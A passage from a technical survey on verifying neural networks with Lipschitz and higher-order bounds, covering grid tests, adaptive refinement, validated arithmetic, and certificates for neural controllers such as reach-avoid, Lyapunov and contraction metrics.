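2. $L$ is a Lipschitz bound for $g$, in the same norm as $h$.
3. The computed values of $g$ at the grid points are correct.
4. Each of these values is at least $Lh$.

Any input $x$ then has a grid point $x_i$ within distance $h$, so

$$g(x) \;\ge\; g(x_i) - L\,\lVert x - x_i \rVert \;\ge\; Lh - Lh \;=\; 0.$$

### What the grid costs

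If we cut the unit square into $n \times n$ equal cells and evaluate $g$ at the centre of each, $h$ is $1/(2n)$ in the max norm. If $g$ is at least 0.1 everywhere, the test is certain to pass once $Lh \le 0.1$, which means $n \ge 5L$. For the small network, this gives 75 points per axis with the layer product bound of 15, 30 with the interval arithmetic bound of 6, and 25 with the true constant of 5.

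With two inputs, the grid needs 5,625 points using the layer product bound and 625 using the true constant. With six inputs, the factor of 3 between the bounds becomes a factor of $3^6 = 729$ in the number of points, or about 180 billion compared with about 240 million. At a million evaluations per second, that is two days compared with four minutes, so a verifier can spend a lot of time computing a tighter bound and still finish sooner.

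Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, gives a formula for the Euclidean norm. On a box from $-B$ to $B$ in each of $n$ coordinates, with a grid that includes the edges, it is enough to have

$$1 + \frac{B\sqrt{n}\,L}{s}$$

points per axis, where $s$ is the smallest value of $g$ in the box. The $\sqrt n$ appears because the corners of a cell are farther from its centre than the sides are. In an experiment with two inputs, $s$ was typically about 0.6% of $L$, which gives a grid of about 250,000 points. If the ratio stayed the same in higher dimensions, which nobody has tested, four inputs would need $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ points and six would need $4 \times 10^{17}$.

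Using a separate slope bound for each input can reduce the number of grid points needed. The small network's output changes by at most 4 per unit of $x_1$ and 2 per unit of $x_2$, so the cells can be twice as long in the $x_2$ direction. A grid of 40 by 20 points then gives the same guarantee as one of 30 by 30. When Preciado bounded each coordinate separately for three functions, the required margin shrank by 2% to 11%.

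### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Measuring $h$ in one norm and $L$ in another is an easy mistake that can give a false bound. The small network has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 4.12 and a value of 1.5 at the centre of the unit square. The corners are a Euclidean distance of 0.71 from the centre, which gives a correct upper limit of 4.42 on $f$ over the square. Setting $h$ to 0.5, the largest difference in any single coordinate, gives $1.5 + 4.12 \cdot 0.5 = 3.56$, which is too low because $f$ is 4 at $(1, 0)$. Badings and colleagues avoid this error in the 1-norm by letting a cell with $d$ inputs extend only $\tau/d$ from its centre in each direction, so that no point in the cell is more than $\tau$ from the centre.

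If $L$ is only an estimate from samples, the test can pass even though the property is false. Let $g$ be 1 between 0 and 1, except for a V-shaped dip from 0.41 to 0.49, where it falls to $-1$. On a grid with points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, every value is 1 and every slope is 0. Estimating $L$ from these slopes gives 0, so the test requires no margin and passes. The true constant is 50, so with $h = 0.05$ every value would have to be at least 2.5, and the test would fail.

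Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, use estimates of this kind to check whether a railway's power network settles after a fault. They train a neural network $V$ as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that must decrease as the system moves towards its resting state. For a system $\dot x = F(x)$, $V$ changes at the rate $\nabla V(x) \cdot F(x)$. Their test requires this rate to be below $-L_V(1 + L_F)h$ at every grid point. They use the largest gradient norm on the grid for $L_V$ and the norm of the Jacobian at a single point for $L_F$. Both are lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constants.

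The formula itself is also wrong for this rate, because it ignores how fast the gradient of $V$ changes. For example, if $V(x) = x^4$ and $\dot x = -x$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the true constants are $L_V = 4$ and $L_F = 1$, so the formula gives 8. But the rate of change of $V$ is $-4x^4$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 16. The formula would be correct for a system that moves in discrete steps, where the verifier checks $V(F(x)) - V(x)$. The rate is also 0 at the resting state, so no sound version of this test can pass on a region that contains that state.

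Liu and colleagues report that their grid test certified a network of five substations in 39 minutes, while a method based on a logical solver failed after more than 13 hours. However, the grid test is a heuristic, whereas the solver was attempting a proof. The networks recovered from all six faults tested in real-time simulations, so the regions identified may well be stable, but the grid test doesn't prove that they are.

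When the last condition fails, a negative value of $g$ at any grid point means the property is false. If the smallest value is between 0 and $Lh$, the test is inconclusive, and the verifier can try a finer grid or a tighter $L$.

### Refining only where necessary

The verifier can refine the grid only where the bound is worst. This idea comes from global optimisation, where Piyavskii and Shubert independently published the same method in 1972. Their method uses a Lipschitz bound and a series of evaluations to find the lowest (or highest) point of a function on an interval.

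Each evaluation at a point $x_i$ proves that $g(x) \ge g(x_i) - L|x - x_i|$. Together, these limits form a sawtooth below the graph. Between two neighbouring points $a$ and $b$, the sawtooth goes down to

$$\frac{g(a) + g(b)}{2} - \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}.$$

The method evaluates $g$ at the bottom of the deepest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones, and repeats.

For example, suppose $x_2 = 0.5$ in the small network and $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1. The output is 1 at $x_1 = 0$ and 3.5 at $x_1 = 1$, and its slope never exceeds 4 in absolute value. The first tooth of the lower bound reaches down to 0.25, at $x_1 = 0.1875$. Evaluating the network there gives 0.875 and replaces the tooth with two new ones, which both reach down to 0.5625. Three evaluations therefore prove that the output stays above 0.56 (its true minimum is 0.75). With evenly spaced cell centres, proving the weaker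 bound of 0.5 takes six evaluations.

With several inputs, the lowest point of the sawtooth is hard to find, so verifiers usually work with boxes. Suppose the task is to prove that $f$ never exceeds 4.1 on the unit square, where its maximum is 4. The verifier evaluates $f$ at the centre of the square and adds $L$ times the square's radius. If the sum exceeds 4.1, the verifier cuts the square into four and repeats the check on each part.

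| Lipschitz bound | Points that suffice for any function with a margin of 0.1 | Smallest uniform grid for this task | Evaluations with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5,625 | 2,500 | 89 |
| 6 | 900 | 25 | 13 |
| 5 | 625 | 1 | 1 |

Refinement helps most when the bound is loose, because only the boxes near the corner $(1, 0)$ need to be small. With the true constant, a single evaluation at the centre is enough, since $1.5 + 5 \cdot 0.5 = 4$. This is partly luck, because $f$ has its steepest slope all the way from the centre to that corner.

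If a function stays close to the threshold throughout the region, nearly every box needs splitting, and the amount of computation again grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit the number of boxes and rounds in their search for the steepest point. The search returns a sound bound even if it stops early.

### Interval bounds inside each cell

The verifier can also propagate the whole cell through the network with interval arithmetic, instead of evaluating the centre and adding $Lh$. With the same rule for splitting boxes, proving that $f \le 4.1$ takes 9 boxes with interval arithmetic, 89 with the layer product bound, and 13 with the Lipschitz bound of 6. Each interval pass takes about as much computation as two evaluations.

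Intervals often give tighter bounds than a global Lipschitz constant, which must allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while intervals leave out any ReLU that is off throughout the cell. In the max norm, the interval limits stay within the layer product bound times the cell's radius of the value at the centre, because each layer widens the intervals by a factor of at most the norm of its matrix.

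With a tighter $L$, the Lipschitz limit can be tighter than the interval limit. In the cell of radius 0.1 around $(0.4, 0.8)$, both ReLUs are on. The output varies by up to 0.3 in either direction, but interval arithmetic allows 0.9 because it ignores the signs of the weights. The Lipschitz limit is 1.5 if $L$ is the layer product bound and 0.5 if $L$ is the true global constant. A verifier can compute both the interval and Lipschitz limits and keep the tighter one, or, as the next section explains, use the slopes at the grid points as well as the values.

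### Proving that a controlled system is safe

Badings and colleagues developed their weighted norms for a grid test of this kind. The neural network they verify observes a system's state at each step and chooses an action. The next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance. The system must reach a set of target states without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least $\rho$. This requirement is called a reach-avoid specification.

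The proof relies on a certificate, a function $V$ of the state that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

- $V$ is at most 1 at every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target set, wherever $V$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, its expected value after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount.

$V$ is like the fortune of a gambler who plays only losing games. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. So if $V$ starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever entering one. The system also can't stay outside both the target and the unsafe set forever, because the expected value of $V$ would keep falling and eventually become negative.

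A second neural network serves as $V$. A training program adjusts it, along with the controlling network, until a verifier can prove all three conditions on a grid. For the first two, the verifier uses interval bounds on $V$ in each cell. For the third, it requires at each grid point $\tilde x$ that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(\text{next state})\bigr] \;<\; V_{\min}(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\,L_F\,(1 + L_\pi),$$

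where $V_{\min}$ is the interval lower bound on $V$ in the cell and $\tau$ is the largest distance from the cell's centre. The constant $K$ follows the effect of a small change in the state. If the state moves by $\tau$, the controller's action changes by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the next state changes by at most $L_F(1 + L_\pi)\tau$, and $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ times that. Looseness multiplies here as well. If the bounds for the two networks are each three times too large, $K$ can be up to nine times too large.

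The expected value also needs an upper bound, because the verifier can't compute it exactly. It divides the possible disturbances into cells, multiplies the probability of each cell by an interval upper bound on $V$, and adds the results. To replace $\tau K$ with intervals too, the verifier would need piecewise linear bounds on the system's equations of motion.

When a grid point fails, the verifier first checks whether the value there violates the original condition. If it does, no finer grid can help, and the verifier returns the point to the training program as a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the cell, using a finer split the further the value fell short.

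### Why high probabilities need logarithms

A high required probability forces $V$ to be steep. Between the starting states and the unsafe states it has to climb from at most 1 to at least $1/(1-\rho)$, so

$$L_V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\text{distance}}\left(\frac{1}{1-\rho} - 1\right).$$

If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, a probability of 99% requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 99, and 99.9999% requires at least 999,999. Even with the exact constant, the verifier would need a very fine grid.

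Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. It then has to climb only from 0 to $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$, which is 4.6 for 99% and 13.8 for 99.9999%. The decrease condition becomes

$$\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp V(\text{next state})\bigr] \;<\; V_{\min}(\tilde x) - \tau K.$$

If the state moves by $\tau$, $V$ at the next state rises by at most $\tau K$, which multiplies $\exp V$ by at most $e^{\tau K}$. Taking the logarithm turns this factor back into $\tau K$. The margin for the original certificate, $\exp V$, is therefore proportional to its value at each grid point. A single Lipschitz bound for $\exp V$ would require the margin needed where $\exp V$ is steepest, near the unsafe states, at every grid point.

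In the paper's example, the required probability is 99.99%, $V_{\min}$ is 5, and the figures correspond to $K = 20$ and $\tau = 0.001$. (The paper applies the 20 to $\exp V$, but its results only follow if it applies to $V$.) The certificate's value is $e^5 = 148.4$, and the new test requires the expected value to be below $e^{5-0.02} = 145.5$. With a Lipschitz bound for $\exp V$, the limit would be $148.4 - 200 = -51.6$, which is impossible to meet because the expected value is positive. Raising that limit to 145.5 would require a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension. The gain is roughly the highest value that matters divided by the value at this point, $10{,}000/e^5 = 67$, so it is larger where $V$ is small.

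The logarithm also makes the decrease condition harder to meet for a given $V$, because by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of the average of $\exp V$ is never below the average of $V$. In the experiments, the benefit of the lower threshold outweighed this drawback.

Badings and colleagues tested their method on four tasks with two-dimensional states, with and without logarithms and the tighter Lipschitz bounds from weighted norms and split ReLUs. The table shows the highest probability they could prove with each version within 30 minutes in at least eight of ten runs. The highest probability they tried was 99.9999%.

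| Task | Neither | Tighter bounds only | Logarithms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

With both improvements, the average time to reach 99.9999% was under three minutes on every task. Tasks with higher-dimensional states were harder. Of two tasks with three-dimensional states, one reached 99.9999% and the other 99.99%. In a preliminary test with four dimensions, five of ten runs reached 99.99% within 90 minutes.

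An exact Lipschitz constant would have allowed a coarser grid, but the program must compute new bounds each time it retrains the networks. The exact method LipBaB usually took more than 100 seconds to improve on the weighted-norm bound, while a whole round of verification took about 20 seconds.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use a grid to repair certificates when a new obstacle appears. Their systems have no random disturbances, so the certificate only has to start at or below 0, stay there from step to step, and be positive at every unsafe state. They keep an earlier certificate's network and change only the last layer's weights. Each grid point gives a linear inequality in those weights, with a Lipschitz margin, and a linear program can solve all the inequalities together. The margin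 must be large enough for any weights the program might choose, so they cap the sum of the weights' absolute values. In cases where retraining from scratch succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times as fast on average.

### Contraction metrics

Preciado applies the grid argument to contraction, the property that nearby paths of a system approach each other at an exponential rate. The certificate is a contraction metric, a matrix $M(x)$ that defines how to measure small distances around each state $x$. This metric certifies a given rate if another matrix, built from $M$, its derivatives and the system's Jacobian, has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region.

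The function to check is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. When a symmetric matrix changes, its largest eigenvalue changes by no more than the spectral norm of the difference, so bounds on the slopes of the entries give a Lipschitz bound for the eigenvalue. If the entries are polynomials, their coefficients give the slope bounds. For example, if an entry has slope $3x^2 - x$ and $|x| \le 2$, the slope is at most $3 \cdot 4 + 2 = 14$ in absolute value. Cutting the region into smaller boxes and rewriting the polynomial around the centre of each box tightens the bound.

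The experiments illustrate how a valid certificate can fail a grid test. On a grid with 121 points per axis, training succeeded in only 1 of 20 runs. The training program used a target margin of 0.05, but the verifier required a larger one, so it kept rejecting metrics in which the program found nothing left to correct. Raising the training margin to match made the metrics steeper, which increased $L$ and therefore the required margin. In some runs $L$ grew almost ten-million-fold, and none of the 20 succeeded. With 2,001 points per axis, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

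When a small neural network represented the metric, the median Lipschitz bound was 413 instead of 8.6. Part of the increase may come from looser bounds rather than steeper functions. Even with 8,001 points per axis, or 64 million in total, only 13 of 20 runs succeeded. The network was unnecessary for this system, because a constant diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 1 is enough to prove the requested rate, and checking it takes only a short calculation at the two ends of the range.

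Preciado also tried an adaptive verifier that needs no Lipschitz bound, because it bounds the matrix entries separately in each box. For three metrics that had already passed the grid test, the grid test took about 3 seconds and the adaptive verifier took at most 0.12 seconds, using 47 to 121 boxes. The two tests required slightly different margins, so the times are only roughly comparable.

### Rounding and validated arithmetic

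The grid argument is a proof about real numbers, but computers round. The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10^{16}) - 10^{16}$$

equals $x$ for every $x$ between $-1$ and 1. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers near $10^{16}$ are 2 apart, so a program returns 0 for every such $x$. Suppose a verifier tries to prove that the function never exceeds 0.5. It evaluates the function at $-0.5$ and 0.5, so $h = 0.5$, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Both computed values are 0, and $0 + 0.5$ doesn't exceed 0.5, so the test passes. But at $x = 1$ the function is 1.

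With ordinary weights, rounding errors matter only when a value barely exceeds its required margin. But they can also make the computed $L$ wrong. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, three tools returned 0.041 for a constant of 0.323. Adding a small safety margin gives a proof only if the verifier also bounds the total rounding error.

Validated arithmetic computes that bound automatically. It is interval arithmetic with limits that the computer can represent exactly. After every operation, the program rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. This outward rounding keeps the exact result inside the interval. In the example, $0.5 + 10^{16}$ becomes $[10^{16},\, 10^{16} + 2]$, and subtracting $10^{16}$ leaves $[0, 2]$. The test now correctly fails because the upper limit of 2 is above 0.5.

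Computing with more digits makes the intervals narrower. Zhou and colleagues use a library with adjustable precision, which at a setting of 10 encloses $e$ between 2.718281828 and 2.718281829. Their tool can therefore repeat an inconclusive test with higher precision, though this takes more computing time. They suggest using slow validated methods to check the results of faster ones.

Every number in the argument, including $h$, $L$ and their product, must be computed exactly or rounded in the safe direction. Preciado does the polynomial algebra in exact fractions, computes $h$ from the largest gap between the grid points as the computer stores them, and rounds the product $Lh$ up. Preciado uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic only to reject certificates, never to accept them, and counts an overflow as a failure.

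Even then, the proof is about the exact function that the stored weights define. The program that runs on the real system rounds, so its output can differ. In the example with $10^{16}$, the program's output never exceeds 0.5, but the exact function's does. This doesn't matter for a certificate, which is used only in the proof. But the controlling network has to run on a real computer, so a proof about the deployed system also needs a bound on the rounding errors in the network's actions.

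## Bounds on the derivatives themselves

A grid test needs a Lipschitz bound for the function it checks, and that function may contain the network's derivatives. For example, a Lyapunov function $V$ changes along a system $\dot x = g(x)$ at the rate $\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot g(x)$. Checking this rate requires a bound on how fast the gradient of $V$ can change, as well as a Lipschitz bound for $V$ itself. Preciado's contraction test similarly contains derivatives of the metric.

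To bound $\dot V$, take two states $x$ and $y$, and add and subtract $\nabla V(x) \cdot g(y)$:

$$\dot V(x) - \dot V(y) = \nabla V(x) \cdot \bigl(g(x) - g(y)\bigr) + \bigl(\nabla V(x) - \nabla V(y)\bigr) \cdot g(y).$$

Bounding each product by the sizes of its two factors gives a product rule for Lipschitz bounds:

$$L(\dot V) \;\le\; \sup\lVert \nabla V\rVert \, L(g) \;+\; \sup\lVert g\rVert \, L(\nabla V).$$

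This holds as stated for the Euclidean norm. If the states are measured in the max norm, $\nabla V$ and its changes must be measured in the 1-norm.

The formula that Liu and colleagues used omits the second term. For $V = x^4$ and $\dot x = -x$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, it gives only half the true constant. On this interval, the gradient $4x^3$ is at most 4 in size and has a Lipschitz constant of 12, so the product rule gives the correct value, $4 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 12 = 16$.

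A Lipschitz bound for the gradient is also called a curvature bound. For a smooth function, it limits the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

### Taylor bounds

A curvature bound can also tighten the limits on a function's values, because it lets the verifier use the slope at a point. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) compares three upper bounds on $f$ within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a point $c$. Let $L$, $C$ and $T$ be Lipschitz bounds for $f$, its gradient and its Hessian, and let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at $c$.

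| Order | Upper bound on $f$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | $f(c) + L\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | $f(c) + \lVert\nabla f(c)\rVert\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 C\varepsilon^2$ |
| 2 | $f(c) + \lVert\nabla f(c)\rVert\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 \max(\lambda, 0)\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac16 T\varepsilon^3$ |

The order-one bound follows from integrating the slope along a straight path from $c$. The slope starts at no more than $\lVert\nabla f(c)\rVert$ and grows at a rate of at most $C$. The order-two bound follows from applying the same argument to the curvature and integrating twice.

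Comparing the terms shows when the extra information helps. Order one is at least as tight as order zero when

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2\,(L - \lVert\nabla f(c)\rVert)}{C},$$

and order two is at least as tight as order one when

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{3\,(C - \max(\lambda, 0))}{T}.$$

Once a program has the quantities for order two, the other two bounds take almost no extra computation, so Entesari and Fazlyab's method, HITAB, computes all three and keeps the smallest.

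For a single sigmoid, $L$, $C$ and $T$ are the largest absolute values of its first three derivatives. Write $t = s - \tfrac12$, where $s$ is the sigmoid's value. The slope is then $\tfrac14 - t^2$, as before. To differentiate again with respect to the logit, we differentiate with respect to $t$ and multiply by the slope:

$$\sigma'' = -2t\left(\tfrac14 - t^2\right), \qquad \sigma''' = \left(6t^2 - \tfrac12\right)\left(\tfrac14 - t^2\right).$$

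The slope peaks at 1/4. The second derivative is largest in absolute value at $t^2 = 1/12$, where its derivative with respect to $t$ is 0. This maximum is $1/(6\sqrt3)$, about 0.096, and occurs at logits of about $\pm 1.32$. The third derivative ranges from $-1/8$, at logit 0, to $1/24$, so its largest absolute value is 1/8.

At logit 3, the sigmoid's value is 0.9526, its slope is 0.0452 and its second derivative is $-0.0409$. With a radius of 0.5, the three bounds are:

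| Order | Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.9526 + 0.25 \cdot 0.5$ | 1.078 |
| 1 | $0.9526 + 0.0452 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.0962 \cdot 0.5^2$ | 0.987 |
| 2 | $0.9526 + 0.0452 \cdot 0.5 + 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0.125 \cdot 0.5^3$ | 0.978 |
| True maximum | $\sigma(3.5)$ | 0.971 |

The order-zero bound is useless, since a sigmoid never exceeds 1. By the two conditions above, order one beats order zero up to a radius of 4.26, and order two beats order one up to 2.31. (Interval arithmetic would be exact for a single sigmoid, so Taylor bounds are more useful for whole networks.)

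Most of the remaining gap at order two comes from replacing the negative curvature by 0. Keeping it would give 0.973. Entesari and Fazlyab drop it because maximising the full expression over many inputs is generally intractable. They tried tighter numerical procedures and found the gains modest for the extra work.

Local limits on a derivative can tighten a bound more than raising its order does. Between logits 2.5 and 3.5, the second derivative is at most $-0.027$. Replacing $C$ with this limit gives an order-one bound of 0.972, which is tighter than the order-two bound with its global constant. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, use limits on the pre-activations in this way to bound a network's curvature within a region.

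The same formulas with the signs reversed give lower bounds, so they also improve the grid test. The verifier evaluates both the value and the gradient at each grid point, and the uncertainty from curvature then shrinks with the square of the cell's radius. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) proved worst-case limits on the number of boxes needed to reach an accuracy $\delta$ with $n$ inputs, which grow like $(1/\delta)^n$ for order zero and $(1/\delta)^{n/2}$ for order one. With four inputs, making $\delta$ 100 times smaller multiplies the limit by 100 million for order zero and by 10,000 for order one.

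On a max-norm box, part of this gain is lost because the corners lie at Euclidean distance $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ from the center. The term with $C$ therefore grows by a factor of $n$ and the term with $T$ by a factor of $n^{3/2}$.

### Bounding curvature layer by layer

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived a curvature bound for deep networks with smooth activation functions. Their formula writes the Hessian as a sum with one term for each hidden layer. A layer's term is at most the product of three numbers:

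- the square of a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to the layer's pre-activations,
- the largest second derivative of the activation function,
- the largest slope from any of the layer's neurons to the output.

If we replace the ReLUs in the small network with sigmoids, these numbers are 18.5, 0.096 and 2, so the curvature bound is 3.56. For one hidden layer, Sharifi and Fazlyab instead weight each neuron by its effect on the output before taking a norm. This gives a bound of 1.93, which is exact here because the two logits can take any pair of values.

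Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a rule for composing any two functions with Lipschitz continuous Jacobians. In one dimension, it comes from differentiating $F(a(x))$ twice:

$$(F \circ a)'' = F''\,(a')^2 + F'\,a''.$$

Replacing each factor by its bound gives a curvature bound for the composition, and repeating this layer by layer gives one for the whole network. The rule also applies to networks with several outputs and to convolutional layers. On a six-layer network for handwritten digits, it gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's curvature bound when both used the same certification procedure.

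Entesari and Fazlyab's 2026 paper takes the next step and bounds how fast the Hessian changes. Again in one dimension,

$$(F \circ a)''' = F'''\,(a')^3 + 3F''\,a'\,a'' + F'\,a'''.$$

Their theorem is the matrix version of this formula. A program computes the new bound one layer at a time from Lipschitz bounds for the earlier layers and their Jacobians.

The powers of $a'$ amplify looseness more at each higher order. If the Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers is three times too large, the leading term is 9 times too large in the curvature bound and 27 times too large in the third-derivative bound. Depth has a similar effect. For ten layers that each have a curvature bound of $c$, the network's curvature bound is $10c$ if every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1, but about $524{,}000c$ if every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 2.

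### When a loose curvature bound cancels the gain

Curvature changes the margin certificate as well. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by $m$, and the difference of their scores has a gradient of norm $G$ at the input. Entesari and colleagues certify the radius

$$\frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2Cm} - G}{C}.$$

This beats the ordinary radius $m/L$ only if $C$ is below $2L(L - G)/m$. If $L = 10$, $G = 2$ and $m = 1$, the ordinary radius is 0.1 and the break-even value of $C$ is 160. A curvature bound of 100 then certifies a radius of 0.123, but a bound of 500 certifies only 0.059. Entesari and colleagues computed similar values for digit classifiers with three to six layers, with Lipschitz bounds of around 10 and curvature bounds in the hundreds.

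Penalising the curvature bounds during training reduced them. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way and certified with the curvature bounds was provably correct on 52% of images for all perturbations within a Euclidean radius of 36/255, compared with 43% for a rival method based on Lipschitz bounds. At a radius of 108/255, the figures were 29% and 13%.

A curvature bound can also prove that an adversarial example exists, because it limits how quickly the slope towards a rival class can level off. In a test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network classified 56.19% of the unaltered images correctly. Curvature certificates proved 47.16% robust at a radius of 36/255, and proved that a successful attack exists within that radius for another 6.45%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 47.16% and 49.74%, and finding the upper limit did not require running an attack.

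In reachability analysis, loose constants can add as much computing time as a higher-order bound saves. Sharifi and Fazlyab bounded the states that a simulated quadrotor controlled by a small tanh network could reach over ten time steps. They used branch and bound on the inputs, with a tolerance of 0.01.

| Order | Source of the Lipschitz bounds | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LipSDP | 4.89 million | 679 s |
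| 1 | Layer products | 1.67 million | 711 s |
| 1 | LipLT, a refinement of ReLU splitting | 0.93 million | 375 s |
| 1 | LipSDP | 0.46 million | 181 s |

With layer products, order one needed a third as many branches as order zero but took slightly longer, because each branch also required a gradient. LipSDP took 7.4 seconds to compute its constants and saved several minutes. On a much smaller problem, the semidefinite program took 0.8 seconds, longer than the whole analysis with LipLT.

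Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB on the same kind of task. Their controller had two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and imitated a slower planning program that steered the quadrotor around two spherical obstacles. They compared HITAB with Sharifi and Fazlyab's order-one method and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Order one | 908,000 | 320 s |
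| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Order one | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s |

At the coarser tolerance, HITAB needed 87% fewer branches and about a third of the time. At the finer tolerance, it still needed 73% fewer branches, but the time saved was smaller than the variation between runs. Each HITAB branch took about three times as long because it required computing a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue.

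The advantage shrank at the finer tolerance, even though the boxes there are smaller and the cubic remainder matters less. This is probably because HITAB maximises the gradient term and the curvature term separately, when their worst directions usually differ. The resulting error shrinks only with the square of the radius, as the order-one error does.

### Lyapunov functions for six systems

Wei and colleagues used higher-order bounds to verify neural Lyapunov functions together with neural controllers. They tested six simulated systems with two to eight state variables and disturbances of limited size, including an inverted pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane and a robot arm. The verifier must prove that the Lyapunov function $V$ is positive away from the resting state and decreases under the worst disturbance. It also checks that a small ball around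 the resting state lies inside the region where $V$ is below a chosen level.

The networks for $V$ consist of layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, scaled so that the whole network has a chosen Lipschitz bound. This restriction is mild in principle, because multiplying $V$ by a positive number doesn't affect whether it proves stability. It also limits how fast the curvature bounds grow with depth. For comparable layers, the bound on the Hessian grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers, and the bound on the third derivatives grows roughly with the square of that number.

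The table compares runs of the same branch-and-bound program on a graphics processor, with order-zero bounds alone and with the higher-order bounds. Each $V$ has two layers.

| System | State variables | Condition on $V$ | Order zero | Higher orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | positive | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | decreasing | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | positive | over 4 h | 0.35 s |
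| Cart and pole | 4 | decreasing | over 4 h | 13 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | positive | over 12 h | 9 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | decreasing | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

With two state variables, the extra derivatives only slowed the program down. With four, they made it more than a thousand times faster.

Wei and colleagues also compared their program with dReal, a logical solver that runs on CPUs. For the quadrotor, dReal had not verified the decrease condition after six hours, while their program took 1.9 hours on a CPU and 8 minutes on a GPU. The bound-propagation verifier α,β-CROWN handled the decrease condition only for the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds, and failed on the other five systems with numerical problems or an internal error.

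The program's stopping rule weakens some of these results. The program reports success once its upper and lower bounds are within $10^{-6}$ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the cart, the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease falls below $10^{-6}$ close to the resting state. Stopping under this rule is therefore not enough to prove that $V$ decreases there, but a nonnegative lower bound is.

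The resting state needs separate treatment because $\dot V$ is 0 there. Wei and colleagues leave out a small ball around it and prove only that the system ends up nearby, which is all one can expect under persistent disturbances. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the region near the resting state with an argument about the leading terms of the system's equations, and uses dReal and α,β-CROWN for the rest. Dividing $\dot V$ by $V$ can restore a margin near the resting state. In the example with $V = x^4$, $\dot V / V$ is $-4$ at every point except 0.

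### Networks with ReLUs

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink that affects the output, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the small network with positive inputs, the gradient changes from $(4, -1)$ to $(2, 1)$ as $x_2$ rises past $x_1$. Two points on either side can be arbitrarily close, so the change in the gradient divided by the distance between them has no upper limit. The product rule bound for $\dot V$ is therefore infinite, as are the Taylor bounds of order one and two for $V$.

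*Hyperlyve* (2026) avoids this problem by checking one activation region at a time. Within a region the gradient of $V$ is constant, so $\dot V$ varies only because $g$ does, and the product rule reduces to $\lVert\nabla V\rVert\,L(g)$. For example, if $V$ is the small network and $\dot x = -x$, then wherever both ReLUs are active, $\dot V = -(2x_1 + x_2)$, which has Lipschitz constant 3 in the max norm. (The small network isn't a valid Lyapunov function, because it is 0 on a whole region, but the calculation is the same.) On a kink, the verifier must check the gradients from all the adjoining regions. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of regions.

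ReLUs cause no difficulty if the system moves in discrete steps, because the verifier then compares values of $V$ and needs no gradient.

A ReLU controller is also less of a problem than a ReLU Lyapunov function, because the product rule needs only a Lipschitz bound for $g$, which can be computed using the controller's own Lipschitz bound. For their higher-order bounds, Wei and colleagues expand $V$ and the system's equations around the centre of each box, but they bound the change in the controller's output by its Lipschitz bound times the distance from the centre. That part of the error shrinks only in proportion to the box's radius, which is probably one reason proving the decrease condition for the robot arm took hours, while proving $V$ positive took seconds.

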